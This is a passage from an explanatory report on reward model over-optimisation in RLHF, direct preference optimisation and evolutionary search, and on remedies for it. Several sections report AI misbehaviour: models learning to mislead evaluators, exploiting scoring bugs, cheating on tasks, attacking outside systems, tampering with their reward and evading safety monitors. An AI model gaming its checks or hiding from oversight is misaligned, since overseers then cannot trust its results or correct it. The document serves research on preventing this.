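The independence assumption is also unrealistic. Reward models can learn from limited data only because similar answers tend to have similar quality. In the theory, the policy gains by choosing answers that appeared in the comparisons, but all the test answers in the experiment were new. The close fit is therefore better evidence for the predicted curve than for the theory's explanation of it.

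### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall when they trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used direct preference optimisation and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat human-written ones.

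For each method, the researchers tried seven values of β, which controls how far the policy may move. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β let the policy move far, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so repeated examples did not cause the decline. The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

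These methods are vulnerable because their losses depend only on how much training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 20%, and training reduces the preferred one to 2% and the rejected one to 0.02%. The preferred answer is now 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has improved. But their combined probability has fallen from 40% to about 2%, and the other 38 percentage points have gone to answers outside the data. The loss on this pair is the same whether those answers are good or bad.

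Rafailov and colleagues confirmed this in a toy problem with a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. But in the summarisation experiments, win rates at first improved as the probability of the preferred answers fell, and declined only later, so a fall in that probability is not harmful in itself.

Developers may not notice the problem from their training statistics. Neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted win rates well among models of the same size. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not prevent the decline. All these results depend on GPT-4's judgment, which has its own biases, so they don't show where people would have seen quality begin to fall.

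### Errors too extreme for a KL penalty

Even a KL penalty may not protect against a reward model's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than exponentially.

The table shows why. Suppose a policy gives answers that score above x in a fraction 10/x of cases and otherwise behaves like the starting policy. This raises its average score by at least about 10 points. The last two columns give its KL divergence from the starting policy if the starting policy's answers score above x with probability 1/x² (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ˣ (not heavy-tailed).

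| Score threshold x | Share of answers above it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |

If the reward distribution has a light tail, the policy cannot use rare, extreme answers to raise its average reward while keeping the KL penalty small. With a heavy tail it can, because the divergence shrinks towards zero as those answers become rarer and more extreme, so even a large β imposes almost no penalty. If the high scores come from errors, the policy's average reward rises a lot but its answers are no better than at the start. The same failure can occur without a KL penalty, when developers keep only answers that score above a threshold. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of those answers falls back towards the starting average as the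 threshold rises.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise average quality without limit. The independence assumption probably fails in practice, as they acknowledge. Length, for example, affects both an answer's quality and the reward model's errors.

Researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers appeared to be light-tailed, but its scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers then used an automated search to find the highest-scoring text they could. A policy that produced the search's best result 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, as much as picking the best of about 1.7 million answers, but would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

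Kwa and colleagues therefore found no sign of the catastrophic case in these models. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the tails of the scores and not of the errors. They also tested only two small models, which can't represent all reward models. The theorem shows that bad policies with almost no penalty exist, but not that training will find them. A reward with a maximum value would rule out such policies.

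### Approval without correctness

All these experiments used models to measure quality. When people supply the labels, there is a second gap, between what they approve of and what is actually good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves this gap out, and give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this gap with real evaluators. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a task-specific reward model, based on human judgments of such arguments, or a general one, based on preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs.

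Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. Evaluators had up to three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, and up to ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from before or after training.

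| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly improved correctness in any of the three cases. The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

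The question-answering results are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that serious bugs may explain much of the effect. The reward models scored each argument without receiving the passage, so they could not check whether the answer was right. The training code also cut the policy's passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer. Under these conditions, the policy could not learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing arguments.

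Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the proxy reward also rose. They had also switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason step by step. To separate the effects, they ran a second test that kept these changes but again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened the policy's passages. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which suggests that access to the full passages accounted for most of the improvement. They did not retest the task-specific reward model or repeat the study with people.

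*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and that many developers cut long texts during training. But their evaluators had the passage, so the reward model worked with less information than the people it was meant to imitate. The experiment still shows that training against an uninformed reward model can produce arguments that mislead better-informed people, but it does not show that ordinary RLHF does so when the models have the information they need.

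The programming result is harder to dismiss, although it did not involve a learned reward model. Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. After training, wrong programs often passed every test that the student evaluators wrote, and their structure was harder to follow. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, but they accepted more of the wrong ones. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

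## What limits the damage from a flawed reward model?

Developers can limit how far they optimise the policy against the reward model, combine several reward models, collect new labels as the policy changes, or replace part of the learned score with explicit checks. Most of these remedies reduce random error, which varies with the labels and the training run. Systematic error, which all the annotators or all the reward models share, is harder to reduce.

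| Remedy | What it assumes | Effect on random error | Effect on shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL limit | The reward model is fairly accurate near the starting policy | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Early stopping | People can tell when quality stops rising | Limits the damage | Helps only if the people checking don't share the error |
| Ensemble of reward models | The models make different mistakes | Reduces it | Almost none |
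| Renewed labelling | Annotators recognise new faults when they see them | Reduces it | Corrects the models' errors but not the annotators' |
| Rubric | Someone can write down what matters, and a judge can apply it | Reduces it | Replaces the annotators' biases with those of the rubric and judge |
| Verifiable reward | A program can check the result | Removes most of it | Removes it only for what the program checks |

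Two other remedies apply during reward model training. Weighting annotators by reliability mainly reduces random errors in the labels, and training on paraphrases targets one systematic error, sensitivity to wording.

### Limits on KL divergence

Under some conditions, keeping the policy close to its starting point caps the damage from the reward model's errors. Suppose these errors average zero on the starting policy's answers and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If the optimised policy has a KL divergence of K from the starting policy, the average error on its answers is at most s√(2K). If s is 0.5 and K is 2, the reward model overrates the optimised policy's answers by at most 1 point on average.

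This guarantee fails if extreme errors are too common, as Kwa and colleagues showed for heavy-tailed errors. One response is to measure the distance with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead. This is the average, over the optimised policy's answers, of how many times more likely each answer has become, minus 1. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the χ² divergence stays at about 100 while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so a penalty based on χ² would not disappear. The χ² divergence also caps the average error at s√χ² for any distribution of errors with a finite standard deviation s.

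*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) recommends a χ² penalty to limit reward hacking, which means gaining a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The paper reports that this penalty worked better than a KL penalty in four settings, including RLHF. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more cautious selection rule for best-of-N and proves that its results, unlike those of ordinary best-of-N, do not get worse as the number of samples grows.

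*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* advises raising the KL limit with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This is a better guide to how fast the limit should grow than to how high it should be. The table uses the paper's formulas and assumes that 1% of all possible answers suit a given prompt. The middle column shows where the paper's own method for choosing answers stops improving, and the last column shows the point beyond which no method could gain from a larger limit.

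| Comparisons | Paper's method stops improving (nats) | No method can gain further (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.8 | 12.2 |

A hundred times as much data therefore justifies raising the limit by 2.3 to 4.6 nats. For best-of-N, raising it by 4.6 nats means drawing about 100 times as many answers. The 1% is also a guess, since nobody knows what share of answers suits a real prompt. A developer can use the formula to adjust a limit that already works, but has to find the first limit by testing.

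### Early stopping against human checks

The most direct test is to pause training at intervals and ask people to compare the new policy's answers with those of an earlier copy. Developers can then keep the best copy. They can't rely on the proxy reward to choose it, because that reward keeps rising after quality has started to fall.

Stopping early may work about as well as a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that adding the penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so its effect was similar to stopping sooner. They warn that this result was sensitive to the training settings.

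Human checks need many judgments because copies of the model saved close together in training differ only slightly. If people prefer the newer copy 55% of the time, a developer needs about 800 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each recorded judgment is right only 84% of the time, the developer needs about 1,700. A 51% preference would take about 20,000 judgments even without labelling errors. Early stopping can therefore catch a substantial decline but will usually miss the exact point where quality peaks.

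Collecting more judgments corrects for annotators' random mistakes but not for the mistakes they share. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the student evaluators' approval rose while correctness hardly did, so developers who relied on them to decide when to stop training would have kept going. To know when to stop, the developers would have needed people with more time or expertise than the annotators whose approval the policy was trained to get.

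### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Developers usually train them on the same data but start each from different random settings. The models tend to disagree where the data leaves the right score unclear, so developers can treat disagreement as a warning.

Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 3.0, 2.4 and 0.6, and give answer B scores of 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5. There are three common ways to combine them:

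| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 1.60 | A |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 1.50 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.48 | 1.60 | B |

Averaging the reward models' scores lets two high scores outweigh a low one. Taking the minimum uses only the lowest score, and the last rule subtracts a penalty proportional to the spread of the scores. These two rules are pessimistic, meaning that they score an answer lower when the models disagree about it. They can therefore reject a good answer merely because it is unusual.

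Before using either pessimistic rule, developers have to put the models' scores on a common scale. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores for a prompt, so the third model could just as well have scored both answers 2 points higher. The minimum would then be 2.4 for answer A and 1.6 for answer B, which reverses the choice even though no model's preference has changed. Developers can prevent this by choosing one reference answer and subtracting each model's score for it from that model's other scores.

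Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold reward model in place of people, and used ensembles of five. With best-of-N, the pessimistic rules practically eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70% over a single reward model. With reinforcement learning, these rules always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

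These results held when the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels at random. Two annotators who each make independent errors 25% of the time would agree on 62.5% of pairs, close to the 63% that Bai and colleagues reported for real preference data, so the amount of noise is realistic. The type of noise is less realistic, because random flips don't favour long or confident answers. All five models in the ensemble also learned from the same flipped labels, so the benefit probably came from differences in how each network treated unfamiliar answers.

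### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces only the part of the error that differs between them. Suppose answer quality and each reward model's error both have a standard deviation of 1, and a developer picks the best of 16 answers using the mean score of five models.

| Scoring | Variance of the error | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
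| One model | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Five models, independent errors | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Five models, half the error variance shared | 0.6 | 1.40 |
| Five models, all errors shared | 1.0 | 1.25 |

If the models share half their error variance, even an unlimited number of them would raise the average quality only to 1.44. The pessimistic rules don't help with shared errors either. If every model scores a deceptive answer at 2 points, the minimum is 2 and the spread is zero.

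*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models in both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection. Reward models that were equally accurate on ordinary test pairs gave very different scores to the answers of an optimised policy. Ensembles reduced the resulting over-optimisation, and they worked better when the models differed from the start of pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) than when they differed only in the later training on preferences. But none of the ensembles eliminated reward hacking. For instance, policies trained for helpfulness turned more of their answers into lists, and all the models in the ensemble gave these answers high scores.

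The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Coste and colleagues measured quality with the same gold model that had labeled the proxies' training data, so any bias in the gold model counted as quality. If human annotators had introduced a preference for lists, it would not have shown up as an error.

Pretraining several language models from scratch also takes far more compute than training several reward models from one pretrained model. Training each reward model on different annotators' labels would take less compute, and would reveal some errors that go unnoticed when the models share a dataset. But each model would then have less data, and a bias common to all annotators would remain.

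Theory also supports pessimism only when the comparisons cover the relevant kinds of answer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* summarises a proof by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that, under this condition, training on the best-fitting reward can fail where training on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. If nobody has compared anything like the best answer, pessimistic training won't favour it.

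### New labels for the policy's current answers

Unlike the other remedies, renewed labelling corrects the reward model's errors. Annotators compare the policy's current answers, and the reward model is retrained on those comparisons. This works well because optimisation makes overrated answers more common and therefore easier to find.

In the earlier example, the policy gave a deceptive answer 0.1% of the time, so only about two in every 1,000 comparisons of its ordinary outputs would include one. After selection of the best of 100 answers, 9.5% of the outputs are deceptive, so about 180 in every 1,000 comparisons would include one. Labelling the selected outputs therefore gives roughly 90 times as much evidence about deceptive answers for the same budget.

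Retraining the reward model on new human comparisons of the policy's current outputs can limit the damage. Christiano and colleagues did this from the beginning, and their Pong experiment showed what can go wrong without it. Bai and colleagues updated both their reward models and their policies with new comparisons about once a week. Razin and colleagues' measurements also support training the reward model on the policy's own answers.

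New outputs need new human judgments, because scores from the old reward model repeat its errors. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a reward model at OpenAI that favoured answers mentioning creatures. Reusing the resulting outputs as training data created a feedback loop that strengthened the habit.

The cost of labeling depends mostly on how long each judgment takes. Making 10,000 comparisons takes about 14 hours at five seconds each, the upper end of what Christiano and colleagues' annotators needed for short clips. It takes almost 1,700 hours at ten minutes each, the limit that Wen and colleagues set for judging a program. The developer has to pay for new labels in every round. Developers can try to reduce the number of labels by asking only about pairs on which an ensemble disagrees. Christiano and colleagues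 tried this and found that on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. It would also never select a pair that every model in the ensemble gets wrong in the same way.

Annotators also have to notice the fault. If they prefer confident wrong answers, each round of labelling reinforces that preference in the reward model. A policy that has already learned to mislead them makes this worse.

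### Rubrics and programmed checks

Rubrics and verifiable rewards reduce reliance on the learned score. When a judge scores an answer item by item against a rubric, length and formatting don't raise the score unless the rubric mentions them or they sway the judge. Rosset and colleagues' rubric-based verifier accepted far fewer failed agent runs than two older judges, but it also used a newer language model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rubric alone.

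A verifiable reward also removes the need for a judge, because it is computed by rules. The best-known large test is *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used such rewards to train a language model on mathematics and code. The model's accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to over 70%. The developers avoided learned reward models because they expected the policy to exploit them during long training.

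The model's developers used programmed checks wherever possible, but the final version still needed a learned reward for open-ended requests. They limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in one stage of training because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Wen and colleagues also found that training on true correctness worked better than training on human approval, but they could train on correctness only because they already had the answers.

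### How policies exploit programmed checks

A programmed check has almost no random error, but any mistake in it is systematic. If the check misses a fault once, it will miss it every time, so a policy that finds the gap gets the full reward every time. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, described models that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the task. When asked, the models showed they understood that users would not want this.

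Difficult tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a policy cheats successfully on 0.5% of its attempts at every task, and the program rewards correct solutions and successful cheating equally:

| Honest success rate | Share of rewarded attempts that are cheating |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 50% |
| 0% | 100% |

If a design mistake makes a task impossible, the policy can learn only to cheat on it. Developers who keep adding harder tasks will therefore reinforce cheating unless they also improve the checks.

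In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested what such training does to a model's wider behaviour. They trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 environments that they knew to be exploitable, all taken from Anthropic's real training work. An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model works, and the program that scores the result. The researchers consider the experiment a plausible stand-in for a training run whose developers made no serious effort to prevent or detect reward hacking.

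The model learned to exploit the environments, and its misconduct spread to other scored tasks. In simulations based on recent security incidents, it made unauthorised attacks on outside systems to raise its score. It was also willing to interfere with its own reward, and it tried to evade safety monitoring. Before this training, the model made no unauthorised attacks in the same simulations, which is good evidence that the training caused the change.

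In tests without a clear grader, the trained model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. They point out that ordinary behavioural tests would therefore have missed the problem. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model also refused harmful requests much as the regular Opus did, until the researchers presented the requests as graded tasks.

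The experiment shows what heavy exposure to faulty checks can do, but not how often normal training has this effect. The researchers chose environments for their known weaknesses, and they conclude only that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent incidents.

Their result also complicates the case for replacing learned scores with programs. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and helped develop the scaling laws for over-optimisation, thinks a policy can hack an automated grader outright but can only flatter or subtly game one that applies a fuzzy rubric. If he is right, a rubric leads to misconduct that is milder but harder to see.

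### How often finished models cheat

Public measurements show that finished models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In late 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, cheating in 62.8% of runs.

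Small differences between models mean little. For example, Faisal gives a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The next-lowest rate was 39%, and Grok's was 78%. Both tests show large gaps between developers, which suggests that training on verifiable rewards doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. Neither test covered how the models had been trained, so the rates can't show which precautions made the difference.

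### Repairing the checks and containing the effects

Fixing the environment can help a great deal. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts. According to its conference summary, simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by about 88% without making the models worse at honest work. These changes closed gaps that the researcher knew about, but a policy makes vast numbers of attempts during training and may find others.

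Developers therefore also need to detect cheating that they did not anticipate. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detectors on programming tasks: extra tests hidden from the agent, LLM judges, and a check for changes to the test files. The LLM judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. A hidden test can show that a program is wrong, but not whether the agent cheated or made an honest mistake.

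Another approach is to accept that some reward hacking will happen and try to stop it from spreading to other behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers changed the instructions a model received during training. Instructions that permitted reward hacking greatly reduced the deception and sabotage that otherwise came with it, while strict warnings increased them. Anthropic's explanation is that a model with permission to exploit a task does not learn to associate doing so with wider misconduct. The model still learns the exploit, so this method limits the side effects of a faulty reward but does not make the reward more accurate.

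Detection can also fail once it becomes part of the reward. If developers penalise a policy whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the policy can get more reward either by working honestly or by hiding its cheating better. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that models may already be learning to evade monitors in this way. Developers can reduce the incentive to hide cheating by using the monitor to find and repair faulty environments instead of penalising the policy.

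## How can a reward model form one part of a fitness function?

A fitness function is the score that determines which candidates in an evolutionary search survive and produce new ones. Tests and other fixed rules can first remove the candidates that fail outright, and a reward model can then rank the rest on qualities that no fixed rule can check. The search will also keep candidates that the reward model overrates, so the score needs regular correction from fresh human judgments.

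### Population, variation and selection

An evolutionary search repeats four steps:

1. Score each candidate in a population with the fitness function.
2. Select parents from among the better candidates.
3. Create new candidates by changing one parent (mutation) or combining parts of several (crossover).
4. Add the best new candidates to the population and drop the weakest old ones.

Traditional methods make the changes at random. In many newer ones, a language model reads the parents and writes the next version. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a prominent example, a coding agent from Google DeepMind. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and a function that scores every later program.

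Developers can evolve several parts of an AI agent, including the instructions given to its model. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) left a 7-billion-parameter model unchanged and divided its instructions into four parts: its role, its strategy, its rules for tools and formats, and its rules for controlling its own actions. Evolving only the control rules, such as never repeating an action that had no effect, raised the success rate from 64.2% to 76.1% on 134 new household tasks in a text simulation. Evolving any other single part made no significant difference.

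Code can evolve too, including the tools an agent calls. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved a 59-line program that lands a simulated spacecraft. It landed successfully 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a neural network trained with PPO. But its average reward was 144, compared with the network's 214, even though the search had used average reward as its fitness function. Each fitness evaluation used ten landing attempts. If the success rates also come from ten attempts each, they differ by a single landing.

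Even a model's weights can evolve, as Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they made 30 copies of a model, added small random changes to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies. They then moved the original model's weights towards the changes that scored well.

### What changes when selection replaces gradients

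Policy gradient methods use the size of the gaps between scores, but an evolutionary search can often work from a ranking alone. *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) tested this on five programming tasks using the AlphaEvolve design. One version chose the best earlier programs as examples for the language model but hid the scores. Another showed the scores but chose the examples at random.

| Task (higher is better) | Best programs, scores shown | Best programs, scores hidden | Random programs, scores shown |
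|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimisation | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 |
| Hexagon packing | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 |
| Symbolic regression | 3.265 | 3.179 | 2.576 |
| Equation solver | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.803 |
| Efficient convolution | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 |

Hiding the scores changed the results by less than 3%, while random selection lowered them by 9 to 46%. An evolutionary search can therefore use some reward models that make reinforcement learning slow. If a model ranks every answer correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, it provides a weak gradient for reinforcement learning, but the search can still use its ranking. Random label noise also does less harm in such a search, because it shrinks the gaps between scores without changing the order of the answers. Methods that weight candidates by score lose some of this advantage, although rescaling the scores also makes small gaps usable.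 Qiu and colleagues rescaled them in each round to a standard deviation of 1.

An evolutionary search has no built-in KL penalty to keep it near its starting point, but it doesn't always drift further than reinforcement learning does. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give shorter answers, using a programmed reward for length. With a weak KL penalty or none, GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. The researchers saw no such hacking with the evolutionary method, even though it had no penalty. At about the same reward, its KL divergence was about half that of GRPO (0.81 against 1.59).

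Their explanation is that the method rewards a neighbourhood of similar models, so an exploit that works only for one exact set of weights gains little. They tested this on one task, with four runs per setting and no learned reward. The explanation may not hold for prompts or code, where a single edit can change an agent's behaviour completely.

The greater risk is that once a candidate exploits an error in the fitness function, its offspring inherit the exploit. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case among 600 logged runs with programmed scorers. In a scheduling task, one program scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions but scored five times as high as the best program from independent sampling. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had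 the same score.

### The winner's score and its real quality

Suppose a search scores 100 candidates. Their true qualities have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the scores add independent errors that also have a variance of 1. If the qualities and errors are normally distributed, the highest-scoring candidate has an average score of about 3.5 but an average quality of about 1.8. On average, the other half of its score is error, as it was for the best of 16 answers.

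Scoring each candidate several times helps only if the errors differ each time:

| How the search scores each candidate | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Mean of 4 scores with independent errors | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| Mean of 16 scores with independent errors | 2.58 | 2.43 |
| Mean of 16 scores with the same error | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Without any error | 2.51 | 2.51 |

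An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by luck. These errors are independent across runs, so running the agent on more tasks gives a better estimate of its performance. But if a reward model scores bulleted lists too highly, an agent that always writes lists gets an inflated score on every task, and running more tasks doesn't correct the error.

The difference grows over many generations. Suppose the winner becomes the only parent, and each of its 100 offspring differs from it by a random change in quality and a random change in error, each with a variance of 1. After ten generations, the winner scores about 35 but has a quality of only 18. If the errors were drawn anew in every generation, its quality would also reach 18, but its score would be only about 2 higher.

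Real improvements also become harder to find as the search uses them up. If the variance of the changes in quality falls to 0.1 while the variance of the changes in error stays at 1, then about 91% of each further gain in score is error. The search then mostly selects for flaws in the reward model, while its score still rises at three-quarters of its former rate.

### Noisy fitness and fitness with a fixed error

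Jin and Branke (2005) draw the same distinction in their survey of evolutionary computation, *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*. A noisy fitness function gives different values for the same candidate, and averaging n of these values divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n. An approximate fitness function, such as a trained model, has errors that stay the same once training ends. Evaluating a candidate again doesn't reduce these errors, so the search must use the true fitness function at least some of the time.

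Developers can reduce the effect of noise by evaluating each candidate more often or by evaluating more candidates. In a large population, a lucky score for one candidate matters less because many similar candidates also receive scores. Research on which works better has produced conflicting conclusions. In the example above, with 400 evaluations in total, scoring 100 candidates four times each gives a winner with a quality of 2.24, while scoring 400 candidates once each gives 2.10. If the noise were small, scoring 400 candidates once each would give the better winner.

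Jin and Branke also describe a rule that accepts a new candidate only if it beats its parent by a set margin. Suppose a parent and its offspring are equally good, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Without a margin, the offspring appears better half the time. A margin of 2 points reduces this to 8%, but it also makes the search reject about three-quarters of the offspring that are 1 point better.

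### False optima and surrogate-assisted evolution

Engineers faced the problem of fixed errors long before language models. Testing a wing design can take a ten-hour airflow simulation, so they trained a faster approximation, called a surrogate, for the search to use instead. Jin (2005), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, gives human fatigue as another reason for using a surrogate. In art and music, a person may have to judge every candidate and soon gets tired, so a model of that person's opinions can score the candidates instead, as a reward model does. *Benchmarking Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a similar method, in which a model trained on users' ratings of items supplies the fitness for new recommendations.

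A false optimum is a candidate that is best according to the surrogate but not according to the original fitness function. Jin warns that a search using only a surrogate is very likely to end at one. In experiments on two benchmark problems, Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) found that the search converged on the wrong answer when the surrogate had false optima. According to *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Wrapper Feature Selection* (2021), the danger is greater when candidates can vary in many ways, because an accurate surrogate is then harder to build. Prompts and programs can vary in far more ways than a wing, so the danger is probably greater for them.

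The standard remedy is evolution control, which means using the original fitness function for some of the evaluations. There are two main forms:

- Individual-based control re-evaluates some candidates in each generation, either the ones the surrogate ranks highest or a random sample.
- Generation-based control re-evaluates the whole population in some generations. *A Surrogate-Assisted Controller for Expensive Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a random draw to decide whether each generation gets real or surrogate scores.

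Jin recommends adjusting the frequency to the surrogate's current accuracy, because a fixed schedule can make the search swing back and forth when the errors are large.

A few accurate evaluations can recover much of the lost quality. In the example with 100 candidates, if the reward model picks ten finalists and an exact evaluation then finds the best of them, the winner's quality rises from 1.8 to about 2.4. Exact evaluation of all 100 would achieve 2.5. This works because the reward model only has to get a good candidate into the top ten. If exploits fill all ten places, the exact evaluation can rule them out, but there is no good candidate left to choose.

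For qualities that people judge, a fresh human judgment is the closest thing to the original fitness function. Unlike a simulation, though, it is noisy and has its own biases.

Research on surrogates also treats uncertainty differently from research on reward models. Jin describes a method that adjusts a surrogate's predictions to encourage the search to explore regions with little data, and reports that it works better, especially when the fitness function has many peaks. Research on reward models favours penalising uncertainty instead. Developers can use both approaches, but for different decisions. A bonus for uncertainty can help them choose which candidates people should judge next, because those judgments will expose overrated candidates. When candidates will survive without being judged by people, a penalty is safer.

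### Comparing scores across tasks

An agent usually has to handle many tasks, so the search needs to combine its scores on all of them. It can't simply average the raw scores of candidates that did different tasks, because the training comparisons leave a free constant in the scores for each prompt. A developer can remove the constant by running a fixed baseline agent on every task and subtracting its score. In this example, each candidate did one task:

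| Candidate and task | Candidate's score | Baseline's score | Gap | Predicted chance of beating the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a question about tax | 1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | 73% |
| B, a poem | 5.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

Candidate B has the higher raw score, but only A improves on the baseline. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the values in the last column, and averaging those values over tasks gives a win rate. A simpler win rate is the share of tasks on which the candidate outscores the baseline.

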